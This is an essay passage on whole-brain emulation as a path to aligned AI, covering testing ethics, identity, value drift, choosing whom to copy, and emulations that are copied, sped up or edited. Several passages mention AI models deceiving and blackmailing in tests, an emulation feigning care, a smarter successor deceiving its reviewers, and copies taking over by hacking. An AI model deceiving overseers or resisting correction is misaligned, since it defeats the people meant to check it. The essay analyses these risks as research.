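| Confinement | Keeps Emma in a secure laboratory and in virtual worlds |
| Stunting | Limits abilities that might become dangerous |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives Emma no vote, no property and no say in the rules |

Several of these are hard to give up without making Emma less safe. A false escape, for instance, lets the company see how Emma would behave when free, without risking a real escape.

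The company might try to make up for all this by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that pleasure doesn't undo a wrong, and that giving it to a later version of Emma does nothing for an earlier one that the company deleted. If the company adjusts Emma until Emma agrees to the treatment, it has made those adjustments without consent. The company could also argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse, but if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each uses as an excuse.

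Bradley and Saad don't need to assume that Emma is conscious. They suggest that it is reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that those interests are comparable to a person's. In one stage of testing, Emma goes through about 10 million years of subjective time in just under two calendar years. Even at a 1% chance, that is equivalent in expectation to 100,000 years of human experience, or more than a thousand lifetimes.

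No project could afford anything like that on today's chips. At about $70 million for each year an emulation experiences, 10 million years would cost $700 trillion. But the argument also applies to a single copy. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody would let an airline impose a 1% risk of serious harm on people, and one copy in a laboratory could face that risk every time someone ran a painful test on it.

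The copy in the scan-then-run argument also differs from Emma in that it comes from one person and should be coherent from the start. If that copy already had good values, its builders would have less reason to manipulate it. But it would remember having a home, a family and legal rights, so locking it up and lying to it would be even more clearly wrong. Proponents trust the copy because it is so much like a person, and that similarity is also the best reason to treat it as one.

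Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest a global pause on more advanced AI and emulations until there is an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment. They accept that this may be unrealistic, and also propose narrower bans, more research, legal protection, and taxes on treatment that would be wrong if the system turned out to matter morally.

### Whether the copy is the person scanned

The volunteer may also worry about whether they would survive as the copy or die. Chalmers gives an argument for each answer. If a scan left the brain intact, there would be two people afterwards, and it seems natural to say that the one in the old body is the volunteer and the other is a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the old body should turn the copy into the volunteer. But if surgeons replaced 1% of the brain each month for 100 months, it seems natural to say that the volunteer survived.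 It is then hard to see why replacing the whole brain in an instant should make a difference.

Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive scan, and is more confident about gradual replacement. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that a person could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. However, the only method anyone knows how to attempt is cutting up and scanning a dead brain.

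Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive as a duplicate. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies.

Asking the copy whether it is conscious wouldn't help. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, quotes a respondent who makes this point. A faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would be enthusiastic too, because it was faithful.

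Whether the copy is the same person as the original doesn't affect whether it is generally intelligent, since a new person with the lawyer's skills can do the lawyer's job. It does affect what the builders can claim permission to do. A volunteer might agree in advance to years of testing. That agreement may carry some weight if the copy is the same person, though people can change their minds, but a copy who is someone new hasn't agreed to anything.

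## Judging whether a copied person is already aligned

If a copy of the lawyer drafts good contracts, its builders have copied a skill. People who see emulation as a route to safe AI hope the same scan would also copy the lawyer's honesty and reluctance to hurt people, without anyone having to describe those traits to a machine.

### Getting values without writing them down

Salamon compared designing a powerful AI that would leave our world intact to threading a needle. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and the range of possible values seems much wider still. Copying a brain looks like a way around this problem:

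1. Human values are too complicated for anyone to write down correctly.
2. A human brain already contains them, in whatever form makes people act on them.
3. A faithful copy of the brain keeps them.
4. So builders who copy a brain get a machine with human values, and nobody has to specify them.

Salamon said that emulations "have our values" and called them "a relatively known quantity" compared with AIs. Even the essay that calls emulation research net harmful says a true human emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense".

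*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post, argues that emulation shows alignment between unequal minds is possible. If someone scanned a person and ran the copy at high speed, the copy would be more capable than the original but would still look after the original's interests. The weak version of this claim is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, and the strong version is that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original. The post expresses confidence in the weak version and the view that the strong one is roughly true of some people but not others.

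This proof works only if the original person is still alive. After a destructive scan, the copy would have no original to look after. It might still care about whatever else the person cared about, such as their family or country, but then its effect on everyone else would depend on what those things were.

Some values also change their meaning when the person who holds them is copied. Suppose a woman wants to own her family's old house. If builders run two copies of her, each wants to own it, so they are rivals. If she had only wanted the house to be preserved, the copies would be allies. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls values of the first kind "indexical", because they refer to the person who holds them. The writer admits to having some, such as wanting to spend the next ten thousand years solving maths problems and not just wanting them solved. So even perfect copies of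 a selfish person wouldn't be aligned with each other.

### A copy that thinks well and cares differently

The third step assumes that the copy is faithful in the ways that matter for values. Drugs and small genetic differences can change people's temperament without stopping them from talking or working. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore argues that a copy's chemistry must be accurate enough to avoid similar distortions for as long as the copy is working, because uploading might otherwise produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

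Testers would probably notice if an emulated lawyer acted drunk. They would find it much harder to notice if the emulation drafted excellent contracts but cared slightly less about clients than the original person did. There are a few reasons to expect errors of this kind.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad sets out a common argument about what modellers can leave out. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond more quickly still, and chemicals can't spread far in that time. Thinking must therefore depend on electrical signals and on what happens at synapses and in cell membranes, so modellers can ignore most of the slower chemistry. This is a reasonable argument about quick thinking, but a grudge or an attachment to a friend can last for years, which gives slow chemistry plenty of time to affect it. Builders who relied on reaction times to decide what to model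 could copy a lawyer's legal reasoning without copying the lawyer's patience.

Outside feedback also corrects the copy's mistakes in reasoning more reliably than mistakes in its values. If the copy misremembers a law, a contract fails and somebody complains. But a copy that cares too little about strangers will judge its conduct by those same values, and may see nothing wrong.

Builders would make alignment harder to judge by adjusting early copies until they worked. These adjustments would tend to fix reasoning before kindness, because tests of legal reasoning have right answers, while builders could test kindness only by comparing the copy with patchy records of the original. A clever copy could also pretend to care about others. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, give the example of a sociopath who can act cooperatively without caring about anyone.

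A small change in how much the copy cares about others could be very hard to detect. Suppose the lawyer gives a client's losses half the weight of personal losses, and so will give up $1,000 to save a client anything over $2,000. A copy that gives clients' losses a weight of 0.4 will give up $1,000 only to save a client more than $2,500. The lawyer and the copy would draft identical contracts and agree about nearly every moral question. A tester who asked about giving up $1,000 would find the difference only if the client stood to lose between $2,000 and $2,500.

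However, someone who gives clients a weight of 0.4 is still an ordinary person. So are most people who take antidepressants or have an unusual variant of an enzyme, and we trust them with important jobs. If copying errors only turned one normal character into another, the copy would lack the scanned person's values but might be about as safe as anyone else. According to the memo, though, wrong update rules could push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach, where experience with people would be a poor guide. Nobody knows which kind of error is more likely, but errors that produce such states are a serious possibility, because an emulation without a hypothalamus would meet the field's minimum standard.

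A researcher quoted in a feature from MIT's McGovern Institute worries that people will give up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really them. The same warning applies to a society that hands important decisions to a copy because the copy passed the tests for intelligence.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Builders will not be able to measure everything in a brain, and they may use machine learning to fill in the rest. The essay opposed to emulation research argues that this undermines the case for safety, because a trained part, unlike a copied one, does whatever its training rewarded instead of what the original did in the person.

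The essay imagines a copy that is just like a human for 30 seconds. Its wiring and forward dynamics are accurate, but its builders never worked out how human synapses change, so they gave it a flexible learning rule and trained the rule until the copy learned about as well as a person. As the copy learns, it slowly becomes less human.

To see how this could happen, suppose that the builders rewarded the rule for finished work. When the lawyer misled a client, feeling uneasy afterwards changed some of the lawyer's synapses and made it less likely to happen again. Nobody recorded those changes, so the trained rule doesn't make them. Each working day, the copy's concern for its clients falls by half a percent. This rate is invented, but it shows how slow drift adds up:

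| Time running | Weight the copy gives to a client's losses | Loss to a client that the copy would give up $1,000 to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.50 | More than $2,000 |
| One month (21 working days) | 0.45 | More than $2,200 |
| Six months (125 working days) | 0.27 | More than $3,700 |
| One year (250 working days) | 0.14 | More than $7,000 |

No test lasting an afternoon would detect the change, and the contracts might be getting better all the time.

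Concern for others could also rise. The essay predicts trouble because usefulness is much easier to measure than goodness or humanity, so training will tend to add ability without adding humanity. Training the copy to imitate people's behaviour would help only partly, for the same reason that a model trained on someone's diary isn't a copy of the writer. A participant in the dialogue about davidad's plan has a related worry that endlessly adjusting parameters could produce a very good fit that hides a bad model.

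How much this matters depends on what the builders train. Fitting one number, such as how quickly an ion channel closes, to recordings of that channel is unlikely to introduce a new motive, but training the whole system on how well it does its job could easily introduce one. Builders who wanted to keep the person's values would need to do as much as possible by fitting individual numbers to recordings and as little as possible by training the whole system on its performance.

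*Alignment as uploading with more steps* is more optimistic about machine learning, and proposes training a network to predict what a particular person will do. A well-known difficulty is that predicting a person well is harder than acting like one, because the network has to estimate how likely each possible action is instead of just producing one plausible action at a time. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the result to an alien actress who has to be cleverer than the human she plays. Such a network might have motives of its own, and nobody could be sure what it would do in a new situation.

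The post suggests making the prediction easier by also giving the network recordings from the person's brain. The next action then becomes almost certain, and running a model of the person is as good a way to predict it as any. The network could instead read off a choice the person has already made, so trainers would gradually give it older recordings. But as the recordings get older, the person's next action becomes less certain and the original difficulty returns. The post admits that success wouldn't be the default. It also admits that some problems of "inner alignment", meaning what a trained network is really aiming at, would still need solving, although these are a large part of what copying was supposed to avoid.

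Builders could also restart a copy before it drifted very far. People discussing the net-harm essay have debated how long a copy would need to last to do useful research. Its writer doubts that half an hour is enough, but guesses that a month probably would be. In the table, a copy loses only a tenth of its concern for clients in a month. Restarting would limit the drift, but it wouldn't correct any flaw the copy had on the first day.

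### Choosing whose brain to copy

Even a perfect copy would be only as aligned as the person copied. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, rejects as "flat out, dangerously false" the assumption that people must be aligned with human values because they have them. Joseph Stalin had human desires, but the people he ruled were not safe. People invented locks because they are not aligned with one another.

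The essay distinguishes wanting things for yourself from wanting other people to get what they want. The second is unusual enough to have its own name, love. On this view, a truly aligned agent would have no selfish desires and would look after itself only so that it could go on helping, which even very good parents don't manage.

An emulation could fall well short of this standard and still be worth having. Salamon was comparing emulations with AIs whose goals would be fatal to humanity, and *3. Uploading* agrees that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness that such a machine would lack. Most of us would rather be at the mercy of a random stranger than of something that doesn't care whether people exist. But this shows only that an emulation would be less dangerous than the worst AI, not that it would be aligned.

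Power could make even a well-chosen person worse. *3. Uploading* says that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, but adds that they may be a biased sample. They surely are, since people who fight their way to the top of a dictatorship aren't typical. Builders could look instead for someone who had never wanted power. But most people who seem trustworthy earned that reputation while bosses, courts and friends could hold them to account, and hardly anyone has a record of how they behave when nobody can stop them. A candidate who did want power would also have a strong reason to hide it until the scan was over.

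There might be few candidates to choose from. Because the scan destroys the brain, the builders would be choosing among people who are already dying, people whose brains have been preserved, and people willing to die for the project. Some might be admirable, but they would hardly be typical of humanity.

Whoever pays for the scan will probably have the most say over whom to copy. A government might prefer a loyal official, and a company might prefer its founder. Neither would necessarily choose the person the rest of the world would trust most.

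It is also unclear whether one brain can contain "human values" at all. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes the view that there are no such values to align with, and advocates only aligning one machine with one person. It suggests that even people who devote their lives to helping others would each build a slightly different ideal world. If so, the second step of the argument should be only that a brain contains its owner's values.

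Builders could copy several people and let them argue and vote, as a jury does. At Schons's rough prices, mapping the brains of twelve people would cost at least $210 billion. Twelve people would still be a very small sample of humanity, but they could outvote a badly chosen member.

### Compared with an AI that people can test

An emulation doesn't have to be perfectly trustworthy if it is more trustworthy than the alternative. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that an emulation would meet this standard. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and by the time anyone could emulate a human, they would have spent far more effort on designing, aligning and testing AI. The memo adds that even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's.

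The argument that builders can see inside a language model is weaker than it looks, because they could also record every neuron in an emulation. In both cases they would have a huge number of measurements and a limited understanding of what they meant. Language models have the advantage mostly because many more people have studied them.

The argument about testing is much better. If each of the 3,000 simulated crises lasted an hour, running a copy through them all would cost at least $24 million, apart from any harm to the copy. Developers can run such tests on a language model very cheaply and with fewer moral worries. Marblestone and Payne note that AI models have deceived people and resorted to blackmail in these tests. That is a good reason to distrust those models, but it also shows that the tests can find bad behaviour before it does harm.

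Defenders of emulation can reply that human motives are at least familiar. Byrnes writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that one attraction of an emulation is that "we kinda know what we're getting". People have thousands of years of experience with greed, loyalty and revenge, and have built courts and audits to deal with them. Salamon argues that because emulations would be more or less like humans, people could design much of the safety infrastructure before the technology arrived.

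That advantage is real, but only for an accurate copy in roughly normal human circumstances. A careful choice of person and a nearly perfect scan might well produce something more trustworthy than a language model of similar ability. An emulation with some parts trained rather than copied, and a slightly wrong temperament, would be harder to judge than an accurate copy or a language model, because it would seem familiar even where it wasn't human, and people might trust it too easily.

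### An emulation as a specimen of human values

Researchers could avoid most of these risks by studying an emulation without giving it any power. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests letting an AI study an emulation to infer what people value, which might work even if the emulation ran too slowly to do anything else. Researchers could also put the same dilemma to it a hundred times in different words, resetting it to the same starting state each time so that, unlike a living volunteer, it wouldn't remember the earlier versions.

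The memo objects that the same things can be learned more easily in other ways. Language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without killing them. If one person is unrepresentative, a project that depends on emulation would have to scan more brains. The research would also lead to discoveries about how brains produce motivation long before anyone finished an emulation.

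An emulation might still show what someone would come to value after thinking for a very long time, which no survey can. But according to the memo, such long reflection is the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up and check. Even at five times normal speed, a century of it would take twenty years and cost about $7 billion, and nobody could tell at the end whether the copy had become wiser or had just drifted.

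The memo's case against specimens seems right for most purposes, but a language model can know what people value without caring about it. A developer who wanted a machine to care would need to know how the brain produces caring. An article in The Transmitter similarly suggests that, because people usually understand ambiguous instructions, researchers might learn how to build this ability into AI by studying how brains do it. Neither kind of research requires copying a whole person.

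### Mapping only the social drives

Byrnes wants to focus on the parts of the brain that make people care about each other. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits laid down by genes. It determines what feels good or bad, and therefore what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. In machine-learning terms, it supplies the reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which draws on this account, calls the question of what signals drive the brain's learning "deeply underexplored".

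Byrnes thinks it matters a great deal whether researchers work out the steering system before the cortex. If they do, they would know how to give brain-inspired AI something like compassion before they needed to. Otherwise, people could build powerful AI of this kind without knowing how to do that. He says nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms are now working on the learning system.

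Byrnes thinks better brain maps would help correct this. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned, and much less about how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain many separate circuits with specific jobs, and a map would greatly help researchers find out what they do. In a later discussion, he estimated that the steering system contains a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons, of which researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show researchers which groups to study first, though they would still need to do the experiments.

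Marblestone and Payne want the US government to spend $150 million over five years on mapping the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. By comparing the brains, researchers could look for the circuits behind these behaviors and use them as a guide to designing rewards for AI.

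The budget looks optimistic because it allows $30 million per brain, far less than Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost. The lack of primates is a bigger problem. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so even if the project explains a good deal about bonding in voles, it might explain much less about human compassion.

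Designers who understood the human circuits would still have to decide which drives to keep and how strong to make them, which is a smaller version of the problem of specifying values. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* traces spite to the same set of drives as compassion and the sense of justice. The drives also might not transfer well. If people are kind mainly to those who seem similar to themselves, a machine with the same instinct might be kind mainly to other machines.

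The net-harm essay expresses doubt that work on social drives can show whether a machine's values would last as it learned and changed itself. Byrnes replies that nobody asks for such a guarantee about the next generation of people. We try to raise children with good dispositions and accept that we can't control what they decide. The essay answers that we know roughly what values our children will have because they are human, whereas a newly designed mind could have almost any. That seems to be the better argument, and it is also the best reason to prefer a complete copy, which would include whatever keeps human values fairly stable, even if nobody had identified it.

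A sufficiently faithful copy would let its builders skip specifying values. They would still have to choose a trustworthy person and verify that the copy had that person's character as well as their skills. They would also have to keep the copy's values from changing once it was running, when they could duplicate it, speed it up and edit it.

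## Operating people who can be copied, sped up and edited

Even if the builders chose a decent lawyer and the copy had the lawyer's character as well as skills, it would live in conditions no person has experienced. Its operators could duplicate it, run it faster, return it to an earlier state or change its brain directly. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, doubts that human motives would necessarily survive in such an alien environment.

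### What operators could do with a copy

A firm with one good emulated lawyer could have a hundred without training anyone. But the copies would share the same weaknesses. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that an attacker could experiment on one copy until they found a way to manipulate it, then use the same trick on the others. Copying would also disrupt elections, because someone could mass-produce voters who reliably support a cause.

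For now, a shortage of chips would keep the number of emulations small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations if they ran nothing else. Salamon considered a case where hardware accumulates for years before anyone has an emulation to run on it, so that billions of copies could then appear quickly.

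At the fivefold speed limit estimated for today's chips, the lawyer could finish a year's work in about ten weeks. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often in digital time as they now do in ordinary time, a human lifetime would contain far too many of them. Suppose a digital society has one upheaval for every century it experiences. If it ran at five times normal speed, its human neighbours would live through an upheaval every 20 years, and at a thousand times, about every five weeks.

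Saved copies would protect the lawyer against accidents and let operators undo their mistakes. Salamon suggests that people could save a copy of themselves at a moment of peak productivity and restart from it whenever they felt different. She adds that Big Brother could use the same method to keep someone's goals fixed. Restoring a copy also erases whatever the lawyer has learned since it was saved. If the lawyer discovered that an employer was committing fraud, the employer could erase that knowledge by restoring a copy from the week before.

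Editing an emulation might cure its depression or improve its memory. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) says an emulation would have a perfect memory from the start, but a faithful copy would forget as much as the original did until somebody changed it. Editing could also make an emulation more obedient. Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

### Why emulation might not last

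Salamon and Shulman argue that whole-brain emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so a period of emulation should end either in designed AGI or in a lasting halt to research.

People would also have strong reasons to alter the emulations. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part disturbs the rest. This makes the brain hard to redesign, but evolution improved brains by trying variations, and engineers could do the same by varying an emulation's biology or education. They could then copy any version that worked onto all their hardware. A single group of copies might also take over, by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking.

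*Uploading Brain into Computer* says emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence. The memo expresses much more doubt about improving an emulated person, partly because other kinds of AI would start out better and be easier to improve. But this doesn't make emulation any more stable, because if the memo is right, people would move on to those other kinds of AI.

Even if an emulated person were itself a safe AGI, the safety would last only until someone built something more powerful. 80,000 Hours notes that humanity might then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

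Salamon accepted the instability and asked whether emulation made a good outcome more likely. The lasting outcomes she listed were extinction, totalitarianism, and a controlled or uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. She thought our chances were probably better with emulation. She also suggested that emulated people might think long-term, because they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical change in technology.

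### How much time a lead would buy

Salamon is optimistic mainly because emulation could slow down an arms race. When rivals are close, each has an incentive to neglect safety. But the United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. With a similar lead, a project running emulations at a thousand times normal speed would have the four thousand subjective years in her example.

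Emulations running at five times human speed would experience the same four-year lead as 20 years. If simulating neurons in more detail slowed them to an eleventh of human speed, they would experience it as only about four months.

Twenty years is still a useful amount of time, but it would be expensive. A team of 50 emulated researchers would do 1,000 researcher-years of work over the four years, but would need a million H100s, at a cost of about $70 billion. Hiring 250 living researchers for the same four years would provide as much work for about $400 million, at $200 an hour. The emulations could add depth, since one person could follow a line of thought for 20 years while rivals had only four. That would be worth paying for if safety depends on a few hard ideas that build on one another.

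The plan also needs a lead over everyone who might build dangerous AI, not just over other emulation projects. At a fivefold speed-up, a rival one year from designing AGI would leave the emulated team only five subjective years. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents faster alignment researchers as an alternative to slowing AI down, but at that speed the team might well need both.

### Copies that act as one organism

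Emulated researchers would have to stay loyal to the project for all those years. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how operators could make groups of copies extremely loyal. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, much as worker bees do for a hive. Operators could create one in three steps:

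1. They select someone who works well and doesn't mind being deleted as long as another copy carries on. Such a person might think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening out. Or they might care about a cause as a soldier does, and be willing to die for it many times.
2. They test copies exhaustively, using staged situations and direct observation of the software, to find out where their loyalties lie.
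3. They save a copy that passes and put duplicates of it to work. After a short time they replace each duplicate with a fresh one, before experience can change its values.

The copies would be loyal to whatever the person cared about when the operators saved the emulation, and the method would work equally well for a constitution, a company or a dictator. Shulman imagines a government staffing its army, police and civil service with copies of one reliable person, perhaps with one copy to watch every resident. The government could use them to protect a liberal democracy or to make a tyranny permanent, so starting from a decent lawyer would help only if the people in charge wanted someone decent.

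Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies, so the loss would be much like the deletions it makes in its routine work.

The same loyalty could help countries keep the peace. Two governments that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusted. The inspectors could look anywhere, because they could send out only short, public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen. Bostrom and Shulman later noted that, in arrangements like this, a country much better at software could hide a flaw in an inspector that the other would never find.

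Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder than Shulman supposes. Teams and firms share values fairly well, but nations much less so, and people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Copies that specialise in different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits more easily. For example, an emulation could agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay to run.

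Hanson's argument is persuasive for an economy, where different workers need different skills, but less so for a police force, where the person in charge may want every officer to be the same. Property rights also need enforcers, and Shulman suspects that these would themselves be superorganisms.

Assigning one emulation to watch each resident of a country of ten million would take 200 billion H100s, about 5,000 times the forecast world stock. Running a small group of emulations in senior positions is much more feasible. The memo estimates that 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations, enough to manage a ministry or command an army of ordinary machines.

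### Wages and values under competition

Nobody has to want a superorganism for people who accept deletion to become common. Hanson's economics suggests that competition could produce them anyway.

Hanson told Gizmodo that if people can make computers for emulations quickly, the wage for a job must fall to roughly the cost of running an emulation, plus a share of the training cost and whatever it takes to get two good candidates to compete. Training adds little to the wage when many copies share its cost. If a lawyer needs 10,000 hours of training at $8,000 an hour, training costs $80 million. Spread over 1,000 copies that each work 50,000 hours, that adds $1.60 to the hourly wage.

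At today's prices, running an emulation would cost 40 times as much as hiring a living lawyer at $200 an hour, so emulations would not displace lawyers. If the cost fell by more than a factor of 40, human wages would fall too.

Time off would also put emulations at a competitive disadvantage. An emulated lawyer who works 8 hours in every 24 has to pay for computing during the other 16, and so must charge three times the hourly running cost. A copy that starts work rested and agrees to be deleted at the end of the shift can charge a third as much. In a free market, such copies would get most of the work.

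This is close to the world that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, whose title uses his short name for emulations. Most ems are temporary copies that will be deleted after a short task, and the typical em is at a productive age of 50 or more. They work most of the time for wages near subsistence. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, summarises how Hanson expects this to change what ems care about:

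- Ems who think a life with little leisure is worth living will make more copies than those who don't.
- They may come to care about the survival of their "clan", all the copies of one person, more than about the survival of any single copy.
- About a thousand clans, copied from elite workers, will dominate the economy.
- Because they are poor, ems may return to the values of farming societies, with more respect for hierarchy, religion and self-sacrifice, and less for tolerance, art and political participation.

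Even if nobody edits a brain and every em is a perfect copy of some human, the population could still end up with values that few humans hold. Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does, and thinks such arguments should change anyone's estimates by a few percentage points at most. That caution seems right for predictions about religion or art, but the prediction about leisure is much safer because it follows directly from the cost of running a copy.

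In a 2016 Econlib critique of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Hanson doesn't take selection far enough. Caplan argues that employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, so predictions about ems based on ordinary human behavior would usually be wrong. This matters for alignment because ems who never object would be a poor safeguard against bad orders.

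Hanson's 1994 essay predicted that total wealth would rise even as wages fell, and another Econlib post reports the two economists agreeing that humans could go on living well above subsistence. They would have to live on what they owned, since their wages would fall along with everyone else's. Hanson accepts that a minimum wage could keep pay up, but places that adopted one would have to compete with places that didn't. Shulman makes the same point about regulation in general. If an economy of copies can double in size within weeks, a country that places no limits on them could soon overpower its neighbours.

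### Selecting smarter brains without understanding them

Competition would also push operators to make copies cleverer. Shulman describes how they might do this without knowing how intelligence works. They would make thousands of copies, alter each one to imitate the effects of a drug, an operation or a genetic change, and test them all. Most of the copies would be impaired or mentally ill. The operators would keep the best performer, delete the rest and start again.

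A test for intelligence doesn't measure values. Suppose operators alter 1,000 copies of the lawyer in each round and keep the highest-scoring copy, which gains 3 points. Each alteration also randomly changes the weight the lawyer gives to a client's losses, which starts at 0.5, typically by about 0.05. The table shows the average result and the range in which about two thirds of such projects would end up. The last column assumes a weak correlation, 0.1, between caring less and scoring higher. All these numbers are invented.

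| Rounds | Gain in test score | Weight on clients' losses, if unrelated to scores | Weight, if caring less is slightly linked to scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.11 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.34 ± 0.16 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.50 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.25 |

A copy that worries less about other people has more attention left for the test, so there might well be a weak link between worrying less about others and scoring higher. That link would raise the share of projects that produce a lawyer who prefers clients to lose money from about one in 40 to about a third. Operators would find it hard to notice the link in any single round.

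Short tests measure cleverness better than kindness. Longer tests could reveal more about character, but they cost more. At $8,000 an hour per copy, testing 25,000 copies for ten hours each would cost about $2 billion, while testing each for a month would cost over $140 billion. A project with limited money would therefore tend to use short tests.

The lawyer may not notice the change either. An edited mind judges its edits by its new values, so a lawyer who now cares less about clients may see that as an improvement. Bostrom and Shulman call such motives "self-protective", because people who fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change may be unwilling to reverse it afterwards.

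The memo expresses doubt that making an emulated person much cleverer is a good way to create an aligned superintelligence, because it is a far bigger intervention than giving someone a drug that alters personality. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose architecture the developers control.

A careful project could stop after a few rounds, while the lawyer was only somewhat cleverer and still cared about clients nearly as much as before. It could then ask the lawyer to work out how to make further changes safely. This seems much better than running all 25 rounds, but it works only if the project can stop without falling too far behind rivals that continue.

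### Theft, computer security and openness

All this assumes that the operators keep control of the copy. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the fear of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from thieves, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if it is easy to steal.

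Bostrom and Shulman argue that an attacker could gain more by wiping out a digital population than a human one. Massacring humans destroys the economy the attacker hoped to capture, but an attacker who deletes a digital population and installs its own copies gets a working economy with the hardware undamaged. If the victim can't tell who did it, the threat of retaliation won't deter anyone.

The first emulations would be hard to steal. A copy would be about 3 petabytes, which would take four weeks to download at 10 gigabits a second, and the thief would then need 20,000 chips to run it. Someone who took over a data centre would have both the copy and the chips, so stealing computing time is probably the greater danger.

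Security also determines whether projects should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness makes emulation safer if the computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they are deeply and unavoidably insecure. Publishing lets more people check the software and prevents one group from having a monopoly, but thieves could also learn how to run what they steal. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and open-source software because computers may turn out to be securable. A project could publish its software and still keep its scans of particular people secret.

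They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If computers could run only 2,000 copies at first, governments would have time to pass some laws before there could be two billion.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

One safeguard is to start with many different people, so that no one person's copies dominate and a trick that manipulates one person doesn't work on everybody. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. But whoever owns the chips would decide which people to copy most. Even if the project began with a thousand different volunteers, the whole population could be copies of one workaholic within a few years if that person's copies were most in demand.

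Slow editing would give operators time to notice changes in character. If they watched each edited copy for two subjective years before making the next change, they could make about ten changes during a four-year lead, which provides 20 subjective years. Shulman expects competition to force people to adopt risky changes that raise productivity, so a slow project would need either a secure lead or an agreement that its rivals kept.

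Somebody other than the edited copy could review the changes. Bostrom and Shulman propose letting earlier saved versions of a person observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This avoids having a mind judge its own edits, provided the reviewer is the original. If each version reviews only the next one, changes that each look small can add up to a large one. However, a much cleverer successor that wanted to deceive the original might succeed. Human reviewers would also struggle to keep up. At five times normal speed, an emulation that sleeps eight hours in every 24 is awake for 14 hours for every hour worked by a reviewer with a 40-hour week. Operators could slow it down for the review, but they would give up their lead.

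Legal rights could protect emulations from being copied or edited against their will. Another Gizmodo article warns that, without preparation, the law might not treat an emulated human as a person. Requiring consent would help, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that operators could engineer consent, or find one unusually compliant person and copy them into "an enormous exploited underclass". Enforcing these rights would also require inspecting private computers, since someone could secretly hold a copy prisoner inside one. Such inspections might be more acceptable if the inspectors forgot everything except whether they found a crime.

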